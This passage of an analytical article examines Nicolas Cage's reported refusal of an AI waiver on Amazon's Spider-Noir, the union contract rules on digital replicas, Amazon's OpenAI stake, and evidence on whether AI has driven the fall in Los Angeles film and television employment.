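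Cage's hint is the only public evidence linking his refusal to the cancellation. Amazon waited for the viewing figures before deciding, according to Gizmodo's *It’s Case Closed for ‘Spider-Noir’ After One Season*. Cage presumably refused the waiver before the series was finished, which would mean that Amazon released and promoted it after his refusal and apparently still considered a second season. When Cage first responded to the cancellation, he did not complain about AI and said, "For me, one season is perfect."

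In a more modest version of the theory, Amazon bore Cage no grudge and cancelled the show because a second season would have lost money without his waiver. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company valued the season at $100 million, and that it would cost $108 million by conventional methods but $96 million if AI could alter or replace some of Cage's work. Amazon would then gain $4 million with the waiver but lose $8 million without it. No report suggests that Amazon made such a calculation. Cage's signature also seems unlikely to have saved so much, because a large part of the expense was recreating 1930s New York, and a studio can generate streets and skylines without the lead actor's consent.

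### What the waiver could have covered

Nobody has published the waiver, so "use AI on Spider-Noir" could mean anything from a single dangerous shot to every frame of the series. The show premiered in May 2026, before the new union contract took effect, so the 2023 rules probably governed any use of AI that Amazon or Sony wanted.

| Possible use | Did the 2023 contract require Cage's consent? | What his refusal would achieve |
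|---|---|---|
| Making a digital replica of him, or using one in new scenes | Yes | The producer could not go ahead |
| Altering his filmed performance | Yes, beyond the permitted adjustments | Only the permitted adjustments would remain |
| Dubbing him into other languages with a copy of his voice | No | Nothing, unless his personal contract forbade it |
| Training a model on his scenes | The consent rules did not cover it | Nothing certain, unless his personal contract forbade it |
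| Generating scenery or crowds around him | No | Nothing, unless he had negotiated a right to approve it |

For the first two uses, a form asking for his agreement would be routine, but a page that let the studio "use AI" would probably have been too vague to count as valid consent. American labour law also generally prevents an employer from using a private agreement to take away what a union contract guarantees, so a sweeping waiver might have given Amazon fewer rights than it appeared to.

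For the other three, the union contract did not require the studio to get a waiver. A careful lawyer might still want one, because state laws on the use of a person's face and voice could apply, a star's personal contract might contain other promises, and a signature would discourage a lawsuit over training.

By refusing to sign, Cage avoided giving up any objections he had, but his refusal would not have kept AI out of *Spider-Noir*. Neither company appears to have said how much AI, if any, the series used. A star who wants to keep AI out of a whole production has to negotiate that separately, before filming.

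The right to refuse also has limits. A producer can still turn away an actor who won't agree to a replica, and the contract doesn't promise a current cast member another season. Federal labour law may help. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the law protects an employee who reasonably and honestly invokes a right in a union contract, so an employer that punishes the employee for it can be breaking the law. But an actor would have to prove that the studio was punishing the refusal, which would be very hard when the studio could point to a 59 per cent fall in weekly viewing.

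### A star, a day player and an extra

Cage's refusal did him little measurable harm. Lee reported that Cage announced at the same event that his next project would be a season of HBO's *True Detective*, although HBO did not immediately respond when Variety asked about it. Cage also wanted to work with young directors who had started on YouTube and made things "from scratch and by hand", and he praised Kane Parsons, the director of *Backrooms*.

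Cage hasn't always been so free to refuse work. Bobainey (2026), in *Nicolas Cage Tells Amazon To Keep Its Money*, recalled that Cage spent years making straight-to-video films as fast as he could because he owed a lot in taxes. He was just as famous then, but a large cheque would have been much harder to turn down. An actor's power to refuse depends on savings and other offers as well as fame.

An actor's leverage to refuse also depends on when the producer asks. If the request came halfway through the shoot, as Guancha reported, Cage was in a strong position. At an assumed $10 million an episode, replacing him after four episodes could have meant reshooting $40 million of material.

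A day player, an actor hired by the day for a small speaking part, has almost no such leverage before filming, because the producer can give her lines to someone else that afternoon. She has more once she has filmed the scene. A producer who then wants to change her performance beyond the permitted adjustments has to get her consent, do without the change, or reshoot the scene with another actor. Producers therefore have a good reason to ask for broad consent at hiring, when she is most likely to sign.

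A background actor is in an even weaker position. If the production hires him the evening before the shoot, he may only learn about the scan then, and he has no lawyer to read the form. If he refuses, the producer can hire someone else for the same day's pay. Probably only the person who books extras, whom he depends on for more work, will hear that he refused, whereas Cage could announce his refusal to a hall full of fans and make news around the world.

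A rule like the Animation Guild's at Disney, under which consent to a scan cannot be a condition of the job, would help both of them. One star's refusal can also help a few stunt performers and body doubles, because a producer who cannot use a replica of the lead for a fall or a distant walk down an alley has more reason to hire them.

### Amazon's stake in OpenAI

Cage's figure of $50 billion matches what Amazon announced in February. Gil (2026) reported in Gizmodo's *Amazon MGM Studios Backs Out of Sam Altman Biopic* that Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI first and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. Amazon Web Services would also become the exclusive outside cloud company distributing OpenAI Frontier, a product businesses use to build and manage AI agents. The first $15 billion alone was 15 times what Disney had planned to invest in OpenAI.

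The deal does not show that the *Spider-Noir* waiver had anything to do with OpenAI. Amazon wanted AI in its productions before it invested, and Project Nara uses models from several companies. But Cage's broader point was reasonable. An actor who objects to AI on an Amazon series is dealing with a company that expects to make money from AI far beyond film and television, and that has much more to gain from promoting it than it could save on one show.

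Film-makers had already raised that concern in June, when Amazon MGM Studios dropped *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's comedy-drama about OpenAI. Andrew Garfield plays Sam Altman, the OpenAI chief executive whom the company's board fired in November 2023 and rehired within days. According to *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* (Knapp, 2026), the film was in post-production and had reportedly had some test screenings. Amazon had expected to release it later that year but was offering it to other studios instead.

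An Amazon spokesperson told Gil that the company had "the utmost respect" for Guadagnino, believed the film would be "better served" by a different studio, and was working with his team to find one. The spokesperson did not explain why.

In *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, an analysis for TheWrap, Cheng and Loving (2026) called the decision the "starkest example" of a technology giant putting its own business ahead of film-makers' freedom. (This Cheng is Roger Cheng, not the Amazon executive.) That suspicion is understandable, since Amazon gave up the film only four months after it announced the investment. Altman also attended Jeff Bezos's wedding in 2025, Gil noted, citing Variety.

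Unnamed sources offered another explanation. One told the newsletter Puck that the film was much darker than the script and Guadagnino's original pitch. Others told Variety that audiences would find Altman and Elon Musk the least likable characters. A studio might well lose confidence in a comedy that turned bleak. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because a less sympathetic Altman would make the film both harder to sell and more embarrassing for a company investing in his business. Gil concluded that it was unclear whether the partnership or the friendship played any part, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI asked Amazon to drop the film.

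Amazon let Guadagnino's *Artificial* go, though it could have refused and buried the film. Guadagnino had already made it with a human cast, so the dispute was not about replacing people with AI. But it showed film-makers how little Albert Cheng's "creator in the loop" promise covers, since a director can make every creative decision on a film and still have no say in whether Amazon releases it.

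## Whether AI has cost film and television jobs so far

Most film workers can't turn down a studio and go straight to another series, as Cage could, and many fear that AI will leave them with too little work to choose from. Film and television employment has fallen steeply since 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, but much of the fall came before studios had AI tools that could do many film jobs, and other causes explain much of it.

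### The cuts at Amazon

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. DW noted that the company employed more than 1.5 million people, most of them in warehouses, so the two rounds came to about 2 per cent of its workforce. Employees in several units, including Prime Video, reported cuts in January, according to ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI*.

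Amazon's explanations for its layoffs changed over time. In the October memo, it told staff that AI was "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and that the company had to be leaner to keep up. The same month, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* reported that he blamed the company's culture and said the company had grown too fast. In the January memo, Amazon (2026) wrote about removing layers and bureaucracy and did not mention AI. But Jassy had predicted in the summer of 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Amazon planned to replace corporate workers with generative AI.

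People can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. A company that wants to spend more on data centres and software may pay for them partly by cutting jobs. In the October memo, Amazon wrote of "shifting resources" towards its "biggest bets", which fits this explanation at least as well as the idea that software had taken over 14,000 people's tasks. The difference matters to anyone trying to predict which jobs will go next.

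In its January memo, Amazon said it did not plan to announce broad cuts every few months. In October 2026 it cut more jobs, this time in retail, according to Miller's *Amazon cuts retail jobs amid one of its biggest shopping days* (2026).

All of these were office jobs. Camera operators, costumers and extras usually work on a production for a few weeks or months and then look for the next one. If a studio makes fewer series or uses smaller crews, it hires fewer of these workers and has no layoffs to announce. Amazon's layoffs are therefore very weak evidence about film crews, whose job losses show up only in employment figures.

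### How far employment has fallen

On 16 November 2026, Los Angeles County published an analysis of its film and television industry, written with the consultancy CVL Economics. Hall (2026) reported in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* that the industry averaged 92,454 private payroll jobs in 2025. That was 36.3 per cent below its 2022 peak and 21.3 per cent below 2019.

Those percentages imply about 145,000 jobs at the peak and 117,500 in 2019. The county had therefore lost nearly 53,000 jobs since the peak. It had gained about 28,000 of those during the streaming boom, so the industry was about 25,000 jobs smaller than before the boom.

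Other counts are in the same range. Quartz (2026) reported that film and video production jobs in Los Angeles had fallen 30 per cent since late 2022, while *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026) put the loss of production jobs at more than 35 per cent between October 2022 and February 2026. The Ankler's *Fade to Black* cited federal data showing that the county had lost 41,000 film and television jobs, a quarter of the total, in three years. The figures differ partly because they cover different dates and businesses. Official statistics often group film production with cinemas and recording studios, which can hide how badly crews are doing.

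The industry was still shrinking in 2026. According to People Matters, state figures showed that the county's film and sound-recording businesses lost 6,700 jobs in the year to May. Manfredi (2026) reported in *Film and Sound Recording Industries Shed 3,600 Jobs in June* that the same sector lost 3,600 jobs nationally in June alone. Welk (2026), in *October Jobs Report Shows Growth*, described the county's job market that autumn as running "at full throttle", so a weak local economy can't be the reason for the decline.

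Payroll figures leave out the self-employed and count jobs without showing how many days each person worked. An editor who used to work forty weeks a year and now works twenty may still appear as one job for much of the year. If AI shortens jobs before it eliminates them, the effect will be slow to appear in these statistics.

### Fewer series, cheaper locations and a long shutdown

The end of the streaming boom is the most obvious cause. American streaming services released 260 series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025, according to the county's figures. The number fell 23 per cent between 2022 and 2025 because companies that had spent heavily to win subscribers began to worry about profit.

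Writers' employment supports this explanation. The Ankler reported that jobs available to writers fell 42 per cent from 2023 to 2024. The 2023 writers' contract limited how much studios could save by using AI drafts, and ordering fewer series was a much simpler way to spend less on writers.

Los Angeles also lost work to other places. The county's share of American streaming series fell from 34.6 per cent in 2019 to 23.6 per cent in 2025. Based on national totals, it had about 90 series in 2019 and 98 in 2025, but would have had about 143 in 2025 if it had kept its old share. Local production of cinema films fell 52 per cent over the same period, and the county and CVL Economics attributed more than three-quarters of that decline to lost market share. This problem is much older than generative AI. *Advancing the Resilience of the Film and Television Industry In Los Angeles* (2025), from the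 county's Department of Economic Opportunity, described a gradual loss of market share over decades.

California's expanded tax credit is a rough test of how much location costs matter. FilmLA, the non-profit that coordinates filming permits, counted 505 days of location shooting by subsidised films and series in the third quarter of 2026, up from 242 a year earlier. Shooting days for comedies, many of which had just become eligible, rose from 79 to 192. The drama *Tracker* moved to Los Angeles from British Columbia. Filming of commercials, which get no credit, fell 15.9 per cent. These figures, from *On-Location Filming in LA Drops 4.8%* (2026), suggest that many productions had left because other places were cheaper, and would return for a large enough subsidy.

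Even so, total location shooting fell 4.8 per cent to 4,171 days, about 38.5 per cent below the average for that quarter over the previous five years. Production spending was also falling internationally, according to *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026), so competition from other places can't be the whole explanation. FilmLA's location figures also exclude soundstage work. If more productions generate their backgrounds and film indoors, as *The Old Stories: Moses* did in Culver City, location days will fall even when the actors and part of the crew still work in Los Angeles.

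The 2023 strikes shut down production for months, and their effects lasted well beyond that year. FilmLA counted 157 scripted projects shot in Los Angeles County and released in 2024, down from 228 in 2022, according to TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*. Some of the missing projects would have been filming during the strikes. But the strikes are a poor explanation for employment still falling in 2026, unless the shutdown gave studios a reason to make fewer projects permanently.

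Mergers may cause the next job losses. When two studios combine, they need only one legal and one marketing department, and they may order fewer films than they did as rivals. In an interim report on Paramount Skydance's acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery, the Los Angeles County Department of Economic Opportunity estimated that nearly 2,500 local jobs were at risk. The final estimate was about 4,500 over three years, according to *4,500 LA Film, TV Jobs at Risk in Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger* (2026). That is almost 5 per cent of the industry's 2025 payroll, but it is a forecast and can't explain earlier job losses.

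The timing makes it hard to blame AI for the early part of the decline. Los Angeles had lost almost a third of its scripted productions by 2024, before Amazon created AI Studio and before the first season of *House of David* premiered. AI-generated video was still too inconsistent for most professional work. AI may have contributed more in 2025 and 2026, when the tools improved quickly and employment kept falling.

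### The evidence that AI has contributed

The Ankler blamed AI most bluntly, calling the losses "subtraction by machine" and citing Amazon's reported plan to automate about 75 per cent of its operational workforce. But that plan involved robots in Amazon's operations, so it is weak evidence about writers' rooms or film sets.

The economic writer Joseph Politano calculated in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (2026) that American film and television had lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of the total. Creative industries as a whole had lost more than 200,000. He thought the clearest sign of AI's influence was that every kind of digital art business was losing jobs while live entertainment was growing. AI could produce that pattern because concerts and plays are much harder to generate than pictures.

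YouTube and TikTok, which compete with films and series for people's time, could also have contributed to the job losses. Politano acknowledged that the effects of AI were hard to separate from those of social media, mergers and offshoring, and that companies hide how much AI they use, partly to protect their copyrights. He also found that creative industries had been losing about 50,000 jobs a year at a fairly steady rate, with some recent acceleration. If AI had been the main cause from the beginning, the losses should have been small in 2022 and grown much faster as the tools improved. The recent acceleration is more consistent with an effect from AI, but it is too short to prove much.

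Two days later, Futurism's *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a loss of the same size. Employment data can show how many jobs disappeared, but the headline's claim that AI caused the loss is an interpretation.

The Los Angeles Times used an AI coding assistant to build a program that collected job postings from seven studios, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon MGM. About 30 of the roughly 250 postings open in late June 2026 involved AI, according to TechFeed. RightsTech's *Hollywood fights AI in public while quietly building it into movies* (2026) described more than one in ten as "likely connected to AI". Netflix advertised for a "Manager, Generative Workflows", a position that had not existed a year earlier. An industry executive told the newspaper that studios "never talk about it in public", according to Semafor.

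The survey is good evidence that studios are building AI into their work, but much weaker evidence about job losses, because it counted open positions at one point in time and not the people who had left. Some of the AI postings were for staff to protect the studios' films from other companies' AI. Studios also do not normally hire gaffers or extras through their corporate careers pages, so the survey missed most of the work that crews fear losing.

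The consulting firm McKinsey interviewed more than 20 studio executives, producers, agents, technologists and academics for *What AI could mean for film and TV production*. The interviewees saw potential for productivity gains of 5 to 10 per cent in particular uses, mostly in development and pre-production. AI had made less progress on the shoot, where most of the activity takes place. Several executives said AI-generated material was not yet good enough to disrupt the industry.

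Those estimates give a rough limit on how much of the job loss AI could have caused by then. With a 10 per cent gain in productivity, 91 people can do the work of 100. If every film worker in Los Angeles had become that much more productive and studios had cut staff to match, employment would have fallen by about 9 per cent, a quarter of the actual drop from the peak. In reality, the gains applied to only some tasks. The executives may have underestimated AI or preferred not to discuss layoffs, and newer tools can do more. But their estimates would have to be far too low for AI to explain most of the decline up to 2025.

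For *The Limits of Disruption*, AD Narayan and colleagues interviewed visual-effects workers and analysed online news articles from January to June 2025. They found that artists used generative AI mainly for early ideas, quick prototypes and help with decisions, and that it was much less useful for "final-pixel" work, the images that go into the finished film.

They gave technical reasons for this. Effects artists need a process that produces the same result every time, because many people may revise a shot over several months. They also use image files that record a very wide range of brightness and colour, so they can later brighten a dark corner without ruining it. A tool that returns an ordinary 8-bit image, with only 256 levels for each colour, discards much of that information. Legal risk was another obstacle.

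Narayan and colleagues concluded that the tools were redistributing work instead of replacing artists. Their method can explain how a trade uses a technology, but it can't measure employment. Even if they are right, a storyboard or concept artist may lose work when AI does the early sketches, though the compositor who finishes the shot does not. Their news sample also ended before AI Studio existed. By August 2026 Prime Video was showing *Castle Walls*, whose final images came from AI, so one of the limits they described was already weakening, at least for short experiments.

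On this evidence, AI has probably reduced some work in planning, concept art and effects, but nobody can reliably say how much. A better test would compare the days of paid work on similar productions made with and without AI. The head counts for *House of David* don't allow that comparison because they don't show how long anyone worked.

### How many more shows would it take?

Albert Cheng argues that cheaper production will lead to more shows and therefore more work. Some smaller companies agree, including one featured in KYMA's *Production studio in Southern California embraces AI* (2026) that thinks AI could be the key to reviving Hollywood.

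A studio that makes ten series a year with 100 workers on each provides 1,000 jobs. If AI lets it make each series with 70 workers over the same length of time, ten series provide 700 jobs. To get back to 1,000, the studio has to make 1,000 ÷ 70, or about 14.3 series. A 30 per cent cut in the work on each series therefore requires about 43 per cent more series. In general, if the work per series falls by a fraction *c*, the studio has to make 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) times as many series as before to keep the same number of jobs.

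Applied to the 414 American streaming series of 2025, the formula gives these totals:

| Cut in work per series | Increase needed in number of series | Series a year needed to keep 2025's amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 460 |
| 30% | 43% | 591 |
| 50% | 100% | 828 |
| 80% | 400% | 2,070 |

The first row looks achievable. The second would require more series than the industry made in 2022, at the height of the boom, just to keep employment at its reduced 2025 level. The last row matches Cheng's claim that Amazon could make five films for the price of one, assuming the work on each film fell as much as its cost.

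Amazon could pay for the extra shows with its savings. If each series also costs 30 per cent less, the same budget buys about 43 per cent more of them, and the amount of work stays the same as long as the studio reinvests everything it saves. If the ten series used to cost $10 million each and now cost $7 million, and the studio keeps half of the $30 million it saves, its budget falls to $85 million. That pays for about 12 series and 850 jobs, 15 per cent fewer jobs than before. The loss is larger if part of the new budget goes to AI software instead of wages.

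In November 2026, Amazon (2026) announced that it had expanded film production and doubled its investment in cast and crew since buying MGM in 2022. This increase came while the industry was shrinking, which is evidence against any suggestion that Amazon has simply been cutting back. But the figure doesn't show how many jobs Amazon added, since hiring a few expensive stars can raise it without adding any crew. Most of the period was also before AI Studio, so the growth can't show what happens after a studio adopts AI.

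McKinsey's research gives reason to doubt that all the savings will go into new shows. After earlier advances in production technology, such as digital cameras, the companies that distribute films and series often kept most of the benefit as profit. Seven buyers account for 84 per cent of American spending on content, so they are well placed to demand lower prices from producers. McKinsey expects distributors to capture most of the value from AI in production too. Amazon is both a producer and a distributor, so it could keep the savings in either role.

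Audiences also have limited time. McKinsey projected that viewing time would level off and that American spending on original programmes would fall by 2 per cent a year, before any effect from AI. If a studio doubled its output, the extra shows would therefore have to win viewers from YouTube and TikTok, or from other studios' series. If they drew viewers from other studios, Amazon's new jobs might replace jobs at Netflix or Disney.

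Cheaper production could help Los Angeles in particular. The county's share of wide-release American films with budgets under $20 million rose from 8.3 per cent in 2019–2021 to 12.3 per cent in 2022–2025, while its share did not rise in any other budget category. Adam Fowler, a co-founder of CVL Economics, said that lower-budget and digital formats "draw on the same crews, stages and suppliers" as larger productions. If AI allowed a film that would have been made in London for $60 million to be made in Burbank for $15 million, some local crews would gain work even though the film employed fewer people overall.

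The history of computer effects also gives Amazon's argument some support. After *Jurassic Park*, studios used computers to make more ambitious films, and companies of digital artists formed to meet the demand. McKinsey found that average blockbuster budgets had risen by 30 per cent over two decades. But computer effects created that work because studios were willing to spend more on each film, and Amazon is promoting AI as a way to cut costs.
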